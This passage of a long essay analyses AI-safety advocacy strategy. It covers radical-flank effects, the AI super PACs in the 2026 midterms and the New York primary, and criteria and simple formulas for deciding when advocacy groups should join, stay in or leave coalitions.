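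In Simpson's experiments, which offer the best reply to this last point, radical demands gave moderates no detectable extra support. If those results carry over to AI, PauseAI can't expect to help the supporters of an audit bill just by asking for more than they do. Elmore could answer that lawmakers read demands more closely than the public does, and that a legislator facing a proposed ban may welcome an audit bill. That is plausible, and the experiments don't rule it out. The comparison with animal campaigns has a further weakness, because Tyson can invest in alternatives and keep selling meat, while an AI company can't pause and keep competing.

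In September 2025, Leicht argued against a mass movement for AI safety, partly because of guilt by association. Leicht accepted that radical groups can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly separate, but doubted that AI safety groups could achieve this, since protest groups and policy organisations often share funders. The public also knows little about AI safety, so a protest that goes wrong could become most of what people know about it.

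Leicht also worries that organised support looks less genuine. He thinks the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed because senators believed the public's opposition was spontaneous. If donors had spent the previous year building a movement, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls to Congress as the work of paid campaigners. Leicht adds that a movement needs visible results to keep its direction. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

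The history of the moratorium partly contradicts the second argument. Senators took the opposition seriously even though it was already organised, with more than 140 organisations having signed a letter against the moratorium. But many of those organisations were unions and professional associations whose members had joined for other reasons, which made them hard to dismiss as a front. A new AI safety movement would not have that advantage at first.

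Alex McCoy of Humans First offers a stronger reply. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. If AI safety advocates stay out of mass politics, they will leave it to populists and industry lobbyists. Leicht fears that a broad movement would push extinction to the bottom of the agenda, but the public already ranked it last among its worries about AI in a 2025 poll.

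Transformer also suggests that organising may prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do. Climate activists spent decades warning of catastrophe without provoking many attacks on oil executives. The suspect arrested in April had already found an organised, lawful group to join, which is a reason for caution about this argument, though one case can't show how many other people such groups have kept from violence.

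Leicht would prefer narrower organisations that speak for a particular constituency, and cites Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. The public would be less likely to confuse such a group with people who block OpenAI's doors. This proposal addresses the worry about guilt by association better than it addresses McCoy's argument, because a collection of small groups can offer lawmakers expertise and some sympathetic voters but can't easily hold a large protest or threaten a senator's re-election.

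## Separate political funds in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 midterms, supporters of AI regulation paid for election advertisements through several super PACs, which had different donors and different views on which candidates to support. Their main opponent, Leading the Future, ran a single large network. The elections therefore look like a test of whether groups with overlapping aims do better with one fund or several.

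### Three strategies

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect members of Congress who want light regulation and a single national law instead of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It copied Fairshake, the super PAC the crypto industry used to help defeat hostile candidates in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future's advertisements cover subjects that matter to voters, such as jobs and immigration, and need not mention AI.

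According to NDTV Profit's post-election count, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress. But the group lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most in South Carolina, where its affiliates put $4.8 million behind the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

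Public First appeared a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican, and the group has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

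Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, including SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, and Manny Rutinel, who designed Colorado's AI law. Most of its Republican candidates lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska held his seat. Those losses were a setback because Public First funds both parties in order to have allies in each.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails in June with money from tech workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported that Guardrails had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, though its filing for the end of June showed less than $400,000 in cash. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign,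 runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage lists Democratic party donors among this camp's backers. In October, Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

Gage credits the two funds with going 11 for 11, because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails' targets lost. Husted is on both lists, so the funds targeted ten people.

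Published spending totals vary widely because people count different things.

| Total | Whose spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs | Federal filings to 6 November |
| $27.9 million | The industry side | The same filings |
| $44.4 million | The side that favours regulation | The same filings |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit's post-election count |
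| More than $63 million | Public First | The group's own figure |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, far more than the filings show for all AI super PACs combined. The filings count independent expenditures, which are money spent urging people to vote for or against a candidate. The groups' own totals may also include issue advertising, staff and transfers to other committees. The filings are better for comparing the two sides because both report under the same rule, and they show that supporters of regulation spent more.

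### The New York primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. He was one of many Democrats in the primary, and Weigel (2025) noted at the time, in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that he was far behind the leading candidates.

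By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then put in $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future had spent about $8 million by the vote on 23 June. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported that several super PACs had by then spent more than $18 million on advertisements for Bores. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Guardrails added $250,000, and another committee received $3.5 million from a crypto billionaire.

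Little of the attack on Alex Bores concerned AI law. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to donors, complained that the advertisements criticised him for working at the data company Palantir, even though a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future. One of Bores's advertisements featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

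Bores came second with about 34 percent. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent, helped by $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

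Leading the Future defeated Bores but got a congressman who may be worse for its donors. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue the group should have backed Bores. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not name Bores, and someone familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because it had shown how much money the movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress replied that people only need to spin when they lose. Later events partly support Carson's view. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it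 in October.

Supporters also argue that the attack made Bores a serious candidate. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack began. That is plausible, but his allies' $18 million must have helped too, and nobody can say how much of his rise came from voters' anger at the industry.

### How spending draws more spending

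Both sides cared about the seat and about how the race would affect other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators elsewhere to see what could happen to someone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry. Bores's donors then had to defend him because an easy defeat might have deterred other legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

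A simple model shows why a race costs more when its result also sends a signal. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and both value victory equally. Each then does best by spending a quarter of that value. If victory is worth $20 million, both spend $5 million and have an even chance, just as if they had each spent $1. If victory also sends a warning worth another $20 million, both spend $10 million and the odds stay even. The model leaves out third candidates such as Lasher, who can gain while two rivals' supporters fight.

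Donors continued to give in response to the other side's money. A week after the primary, Public First Action, the nonprofit in Public First's network, said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Guardrails was also founded to oppose Leading the Future. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws.

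The escalation ended before the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

### What Anthropic's money does for Public First

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither may be used to influence a candidate's election. It had not publicised this restriction in February, and many news outlets assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected them in April.

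That mistake probably helped Public First. Because a rich company appeared to be backing it, perhaps with many more millions to come, it looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future. Politicians could feel safer supporting regulation, and other donors had a reason to join. Transformer suggested that Public First might really be a "paper tiger", but in the second quarter the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC. If it respected Anthropic's restriction, that money came from other donors.

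Restricted money can also allow a nonprofit to spend more on elections. Tax rules bar this kind of nonprofit from making election campaigning its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. So if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

In return, Public First has to defend its association with Anthropic. In the speech, Lasher treated the contest as one between two companies, and Sledge counts both networks as industry money. Signatories of November's statement against Anthropic believe it lobbies for self-serving rules, and anyone who shares that view can make the same charge against candidates Public First supports. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has warned instead of "extreme ideological gatekeepers". It is hard for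 a group to be both a commercial front and ideologically extreme, but opponents can use whichever charge suits their audience.

Guardrails wants to make AI money "politically toxic", although it takes donations from AI-industry employees itself. Its message creates a different problem for Public First, because voters who accept it may not distinguish Anthropic's money from Andreessen's.

Anthropic and its allies may also come to want different laws. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also leads, signed the September letter demanding that states keep the right to go further than federal law. A federal bill with strict audits and limited preemption could therefore satisfy Anthropic but not Americans for Responsible Innovation.

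### One fund or several

In July 2026 Leicht called for "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", citing the New York race as a warning. A few closely connected funds are easy to identify, so opponents can raise money against them and derail their efforts while spending a fraction as much. When only two networks matter, each also has to stop the other's candidates to protect its reputation for winning. Leicht would prefer many funds with different politics. A Republican worried about national security could then take money from donors who share that worry, and a left-wing populist could accept help from a group with no ties to AI companies.

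Separate funds would also limit the damage when one fails. In an earlier essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argued that most AI safety organisations suffered from the backlash to SB 1047, including those that had not led the campaign, because outsiders saw them all as one movement. Leicht accepts that a more varied set of groups would sometimes fight each other.

The opposing argument is that one well-funded organisation can find the most promising strategy and commit all its resources to it. According to Leicht, supporters of this view expect Democrats to lead on regulation. They think no Democrat can succeed against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so money for anyone else would be wasted.

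A large fund can also make a more believable promise. Carson has said no official who backs AI safeguards will "stand alone". A legislator facing an $8 million attack would trust that promise more from one group with $80 million than from sixteen groups with $5 million each, because each of the sixteen might wait for another to pay.

Leicht replies that extra money achieves little once a fund has a message that politicians are willing to defend, and that Bores lost despite $19 million spent to elect him. But that money came from several super PACs and still looked like one side of a two-sided fight. Dividing money among more committees evidently doesn't give them separate reputations. Leicht's plan would need funds that differ in their politics. The closest examples, Guardrails and Tomorrow Together, were both founded or led by Democrats.

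### Why the results cannot settle it

Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails and Tomorrow Together helped defeat were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had a 50 percent chance of losing without the funds' help, and their results were independent, all nine would lose only once in 512 elections. If the Democratic wave had raised each one's chance of losing to 90 percent, all nine would lose 39 percent of the time. The same national swing also affected all nine races, which makes it even more likely that all nine would lose.

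The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails spent more than $1 million against him and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and $300,000 on the challenger who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Gomez's loss is the best evidence that Guardrails made a difference, because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain it, but it is only one race.

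Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's won 59 percent, but safe seats distort this comparison in Leading the Future's favour, since many of its winners would have won without it. Public First's results also followed party lines, with its Democrats doing well and its Republicans mostly losing, although it had chosen and funded both.

Voters had other reasons to reject candidates associated with the industry. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A fairer test would compare the Republicans the funds attacked with equally vulnerable Republicans they did not attack. Even that comparison would show only whether the advertisements worked, because the funds differed in their messages, targets and party ties as well as in number.

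Backing a winning candidate also doesn't guarantee influence over them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who will be Florida's next governor, and he later endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

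## Criteria for joining, staying in or leaving a coalition

Election results don't show which allies a group should have, and a group invited to join a coalition often has to answer within days. If cooperation is the default, the group needs to look for a specific reason to stay out or, later, to leave. Seven questions cover most of the likely reasons. It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change each answer, because groups can easily keep believing an answer for years after the facts have changed.

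| Question | A reason to cooperate | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do we want the same text, or only the same slogan? | Both groups accept the same draft clause | The groups turn out to define its main term differently |
| Does joint pressure raise the chance of success? | Undecided legislators care what the ally thinks | Their staff say the ally's support makes no difference, or puts them off |
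| Would the ally's other aims do harm? | The alliance does little to advance them | The ally uses the coalition's contacts or money for a campaign the group opposes |
| Can we still state our own view? | The group has disagreed in public and kept its place | An ally asks it to withdraw or delay a statement |
| Does the ally reciprocate? | The ally has worked for a clause that only the group cares about | The ally accepts a separate deal without warning |
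| Can we leave at low cost? | The group has its own staff, donors and contacts | The coalition starts paying for work the group can't do without |
| Is there time for a reputation to pay off? | The groups expect to meet again over several bills | A vote that would settle the issue for good is close |

A group should stay out of a coalition if joint pressure would add nothing, or if the ally's other aims would do more harm than the law they both support would do good. If the answers to the other questions are bad, the group should usually cooperate more loosely, such as by signing one letter instead of running a joint campaign.

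### Finding the answers

Allies can want the same policy for different reasons. *Social movement coalitions* (2017), Van Dyke and Amos's review of research on how alliances form and end, describes the campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Farmers in the American West saw a threat from big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led people to drink, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role in protecting the household. These differences helped broaden the coalition. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose agreement may be enough for a temporary alliance, but that groups that meet often and plan events together need to agree on more.

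Prospective allies can easily test whether they agree by each marking up the same one-page draft before anyone announces the alliance. Campaigners against superintelligence would have learned early from this test that they define "superintelligence" in at least three ways.

Whether joint pressure helps depends on who the ally is and who needs persuading. Convergence's *Winning Coalitions* draws on observations of more than 1,700 coalitions, and its main lesson is that they vary. An undecided legislator's staff can often say which allies would matter to the legislator.

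An ally's harmful aims count against an alliance only to the extent that the alliance advances them. Suppose a group and its ally both want a law that would do 50 units of good, and the alliance raises its chance of passing by five percentage points, for an expected gain of 2.5. The ally also wants a second law that would do 30 units of harm. If the alliance raises that law's chance by two points, the expected harm is 0.6 and the group should join. If the alliance gives the ally enough standing to raise it by ten points, the expected harm is 3 and the group should stay out.

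Pressure on a group to change its message can be hard to notice, because it may come as an offer of help. Van Dyke and Amos cite research on the Ogoni people of Nigeria, whose main goal was indigenous rights and autonomy. To win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they played down that goal and stressed environmental damage and economic exploitation. A small AI ethics group with a rich AI safety ally could face the same pressure. It can test its freedom early by publishing a minor disagreement and seeing how the ally reacts.

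Members' views can also change without any pressure. In a Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups, members came to campaign on issues they had never taken a position on. They may have learned from each other. A group can check whether its own position changed this way by asking whether it could justify the new position to its supporters without mentioning the ally.

Offers from opponents are a good test of reciprocity between allies. In June 2026 the White House and congressional Republicans tried to pair preemption with bills on children's online safety, and White House offices reportedly met child-safety groups, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. A child-safety group would have shown good faith by telling its AI safety allies about such a meeting, whatever it decided afterwards, and bad faith by endorsing the package without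 telling them.

Reciprocity matters less when an ally's success helps the group anyway. *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the term "trade+" for cases where one party helps another and expects nothing back because both want the result. If two AI safety groups want the same audit rules, one can help the other draft them without keeping count of favours. But each has to trust that the other shares its aims.

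How much a member loses by leaving depends on what it has contributed and what it has come to rely on. In *Factors Contributing to Coalition Maintenance*, Roberts-DeGennaro (1986) concluded from a case study that a coalition's survival seems to depend on whether members can count on a return from the resources they commit. The Wisconsin network lasted ten years, partly because unions supplied support staff and means of communication, and it collapsed partly because those resources declined. A member that had built its own mailing list would have lost less when the network collapsed.

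A group that never expects to work with a particular ally again still has some reason to treat it well, because other potential allies can see how it behaves. 80,000 Hours points out that people have this information about each other, unlike the strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, which couldn't see how their opponents had treated others. With a new Congress about to convene, most American groups also have at least two years of bills ahead of them.

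### When allies reject a deal

Suppose lawmakers offer a deal that one group finds acceptable and its allies oppose, as the Great American AI Act might have been for an AI safety group. The group has to compare the draft with what might happen if it refuses. Let D be the value of the draft law, L the value of a better law that might pass later, N the value of having no new federal law, and C the cost of breaking with its allies. If p is the chance that the later law passes, accepting is worth D − C and refusing is worth pL + (1 − p)N. Refusing is better when

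p > (D − C − N)/(L − N).

Suppose, for illustration, that D = 60, L = 100 and N = 20. N is above zero because state laws would stay in force. If breaking with allies does the group no harm (C = 0), the threshold is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50 percent, so the group should refuse only if it thinks the better law is more likely than not. If C = 15, the threshold falls to 25/80, or about 31 percent. Groups can't measure the value of a law this precisely, but they can use the formula to see which disagreements matter.

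Delay makes refusing less attractive. Suppose the group gives equal weight to each of the next ten years, and the better law would arrive two years late. Two years without a law and eight with the better one would be worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 84 instead of 100. If the group expects the greatest danger early, so that half of what is at stake falls in the first two years, the late law is worth 60, the same as the draft.

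| Assumption | Threshold if C = 0 | Threshold if C = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The better law arrives at once | 50% | 31% |
| It arrives two years late, and all ten years matter equally | 63% | 39% |
| It arrives two years late, and half of what is at stake falls in those years | 100% | 63% |
| It arrives at once, but states keep passing good laws, so N = 35 | 38% | 15% |
| It arrives at once, but courts strike down many state laws, so N = 5 | 58% | 42% |

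People who expect dangerous AI very soon should therefore be more willing to accept an imperfect law, unless they think it would do nothing about the danger. But a group that expects states to keep legislating can wait. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned supporters of preemption that it gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting different laws. If he is right, delay helps groups that oppose preemption.

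C is probably the hardest number to estimate, and small errors can reverse the decision. In the original example, each additional point of C lowers the threshold by 1.25 percentage points. A group that puts the chance of a better law at 40 percent should accept the draft if C is below 8 and refuse if it is above 8. Its leaders could easily misjudge C by enough to make the wrong choice, particularly if they talk to their allies every day and vividly imagine those allies' anger.

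Research suggests that a split between allies does real but limited damage. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, studied the break between two large coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER. The split weakened ties between the former partners, but groups that had stayed out of the quarrel could act as go-betweens, and the movement's existing networks reduced the damage. A group with many connections therefore risks less when one alliance breaks than a group with few.

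Schubert and Cotton-Barratt point out that a break may also harm the group's wider community. If a break does 5 units of harm to an AI safety group and 10 to other AI safety groups, the first group should set C at 15 if it cares about their shared cause.

Refusing can also damage relationships with the lawmakers who made the offer. If that damage is R, the threshold becomes (D − C + R − N)/(L − N). When C and R are both 15, they cancel out and the threshold returns to 50 percent. Leicht in effect complained that AI safety groups had ignored this damage in the case of the advertisements against Lori Trahan.

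The formula also treats the group's decision as if it determined whether the draft becomes law, but few groups have that much influence. Suppose an endorsement would raise the draft's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and that no better law could ever follow. The endorsement would be worth 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4, but the loss from breaking with allies would still be 15. A group in this position has little reason to endorse the draft over its allies' objections. It has equally little reason to pay for attacks on the sponsor, since it can stay neutral.

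Recent events give only a rough idea of how likely a better law is. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September 2026, and that Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election. In November, Trahan offered to let stricter state laws stand. The House's likely offer had improved, but a bill still needed Republican votes in the Senate, so L had probably risen more than p.

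A later law can also be worse than the one on offer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry. L should therefore be the average value of the laws that might realistically pass, not the value of the law the group would like to write.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht warned in late 2025 that if AI safety advocates helped drive the Tech Right out of the Trump administration, populists with a poor grasp of the technology would probably replace it. The midterms didn't test this prediction, because they changed who controls Congress and not who runs the administration. But it is still a good reason to ask who would replace an opponent before helping to force that opponent out.

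### Arrangements between joining and refusing

A coalition limited to one bill is easier to leave, because it ends when the bill passes or fails. *To Be (A Coalition) Or Not To Be (A Coalition)* (2014), a guide from the campaign consultancy M+R, recommends a small set of specific, achievable goals. The temporary alliances behind the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle were narrower still, since each formed around one event. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compares successful and failed attempts to form these alliances, and finds that common interests and a common way of presenting the issue were necessary but not enough. Even an alliance that will last only a few weeks needs someone to manage conflicts between members.

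Members can also agree on a right to dissent. One workable version lets members publish their disagreement with a joint position but bars them from lobbying against it while they remain in the coalition. Bostrom and colleagues have a slogan for something similar, "comply in action, defy in thought", although a member group that must also keep its disagreement private gives up much more. The City of Tucson, Arizona, includes a comparable rule for its public committees in its *Sample Ground Rules for BCC Meetings*. Each person reserves the right to disagree with any proposal but agrees to consider the interests of the group as a whole.

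A right to dissent shouldn't let a member control a decision it doesn't intend to follow. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on whether to cool the planet artificially, when one of them will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be fair to deny that country a vote. An advocacy coalition could similarly let a member opt out of a campaign, provided it doesn't vote on the campaign's demands.

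These rules are easier to agree on before a crisis. M+R recommends setting clear terms for each level of membership and settling how the coalition will make decisions before the campaign peaks, particularly if some members contribute much more than others. For example, a union that supplies most of the volunteers and an AI safety group that supplies most of the money may disagree about who should decide. The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a survey of the literature, also lists governance and power sharing among the conditions that help coalitions succeed.

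Groups can pursue a common goal without always acting together if they divide the work. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protest events, in which coalitions mobilised more people when one organisation led the planning and others concentrated on turnout. In AI policy, Leicht proposes that some organisations communicate what experts agree on, others do policy research and others campaign in public. Researchers who need both parties' trust would then not have to defend campaigners' slogans.

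Leicht adds that open disagreement between AI safety groups can make them more credible if it is genuine. Groups that secretly agree on who will play the radical would look much worse if someone published their emails. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a left-wing campaigner, describes a looser approach called "supportive non-coordination", in which conservatives and leftists who worry about AI would each work from their own politics without pretending to be the other. This avoids most of the drawbacks of a coalition, but nobody is responsible for noticing when two campaigns interfere with each other.

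A group that intends to oppose its allies in public can at least tell them first. Tucson's committees have a "no surprises" rule, under which members raise concerns when they arise rather than late in the discussion. A few days' notice gives allies time to correct mistakes, offer a change or prepare a reply. It also gives them time to leak the statement or pressure the group's funders, so longer notice isn't always better. A group that has learned of an immediate danger to the public shouldn't wait.

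Allies can also agree to delay action for a fixed period. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. Advocacy groups could make a smaller promise, such as not to endorse or attack a new bill until they have read it and met. In May 2026 such a promise would have kept Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners from opposing Trahan's draft before they had seen it, though they would have lost some weeks in which to pressure her.

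### Good and bad reasons to leave

Broken promises are a good reason to leave a coalition, but a single one may be accidental. 80,000 Hours describes "tit for two tats", a strategy of retaliating only after the other side has failed to cooperate twice. It prevents one misunderstanding from starting endless retaliation, but it is easier to exploit if many of the other players are aggressive. A coalition should probably give a second chance to an ally that misses a deadline, but not to one that secretly traded away the group's main clause, since that couldn't have been an accident.

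Amendments to a bill can remove a group's reason for joining a coalition even if every ally has behaved well. An organisation that supported SB 53 mainly for its independent audits had good reason to reconsider when the September amendments removed them. This decision is easier to make fairly if the group wrote down its minimum terms when it joined. Otherwise it may accept a series of cuts that each seem too small to dispute, and end up campaigning for a bill it would have rejected at the start.

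New evidence can also change whether an alliance is worth staying in. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. In AI policy, a group that joined an alliance for voluntary safety tests could reasonably leave if companies repeatedly ignored the results, because voluntary tests would no longer seem likely to prevent harm.

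A coalition can also lose its purpose when the threat it formed to oppose disappears, or seems to. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of an antiwar coalition that dissolved after Democrats won the White House, even though American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. It dissolved because many Democratic activists had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem. The alliance against preemption may now face the same danger. With Democrats about to control Congress, members could reasonably move their staff to other work, but Trump's executive order against state AI laws is still in force.

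Sometimes allies can no longer avoid an issue they had set aside. Feminists for Life, an anti-abortion group, had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against sexual and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, abortion became central to the feminist movement, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners. Age checks could similarly divide child-safety and civil liberties groups if they became the main question in AI policy, and a member could then leave the coalition without anyone having done anything wrong.

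A few early failures are a poor reason to leave a coalition, because effective coalitions often fail too. Suppose a coalition doubles a bill's chance of passing each year from 10 percent to 20 percent. The bill will still fail two years in a row 64 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without the coalition. A group that initially saw a 50 percent chance that the coalition helped should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent after two failures. It would learn more by asking legislators why they voted no.

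A group can easily mistake its rivalry with another organisation for a matter of principle. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes people in AI policy who remember old fights, such as the one over SB 1047, and console themselves for their declining influence with a fight they can win, even in a small part of the debate. Leicht argues that beating another camp should not be a main policy goal. He was promoting a compromise between those camps, but his point does not depend on that compromise. A group can ask whether it would object to the same clause if a different organisation had proposed it.

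A group that competes with similar allies for donors and credit may have a legitimate reason to campaign under its own name if it fears being overlooked. It should give that reason rather than invent an objection to the bill. It can often solve the problem by publishing its own work while staying in the coalition.

A group that leaves can keep C low by finishing promised work, keeping allies' confidences and naming the clause or event that led to its decision. It should also stay in touch with organisations that both sides trust. Van Dyke and Amos found that such bridging organisations can help a coalition survive by calming conflicts between members, and after a split they may be the only ones able to reunite the former allies.

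### Whether explicit criteria encourage betrayal

One objection to these criteria is that a group that wants to leave will find a question it can use to justify leaving. The formula is especially easy to misuse this way. If the chance of a better law is 40 percent, a leader who wants the deal can set C at 5 and one who opposes it can set C at 10, and nobody can prove either wrong.

*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* explains why such exceptions add up. In a community that shares a water supply, each person may correctly think that a little of their rubbish will do no harm, but if everyone reasons this way, they ruin the water. Trust between advocacy groups is also a shared good, so each group may see its own exception as harmless even when the exceptions together make alliances impossible. On this view, a simple rule such as "keep your word to your allies" works better than calculating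 case by case because it leaves less room for excuses.

But groups without written criteria also make exceptions, and their allies can't check the reasons. If a group has told its allies that it will leave if a bill loses its audits, anyone can read the bill to see whether it has. The group can also ask someone who would lose from its departure to check its reasoning for errors. And it can require a wide margin, for instance by breaking with allies over a deal only if the deal would still be worth accepting at twice the estimated C. In the original example, doubling C from 15 to 30 means the group would break with its allies only if it put the chance of a better law below 12.5 percent.

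These precautions don't protect a group whose leaders are determined to deceive themselves. They work best when a group uses the criteria to decide what to promise, then keeps its promises even if it later calculates that breaking them would be better. An AI safety group that isn't sure it could turn down a strong federal audit law should say so when it joins an alliance against preemption. Its allies may trust it less at first, but they will know what it has promised.
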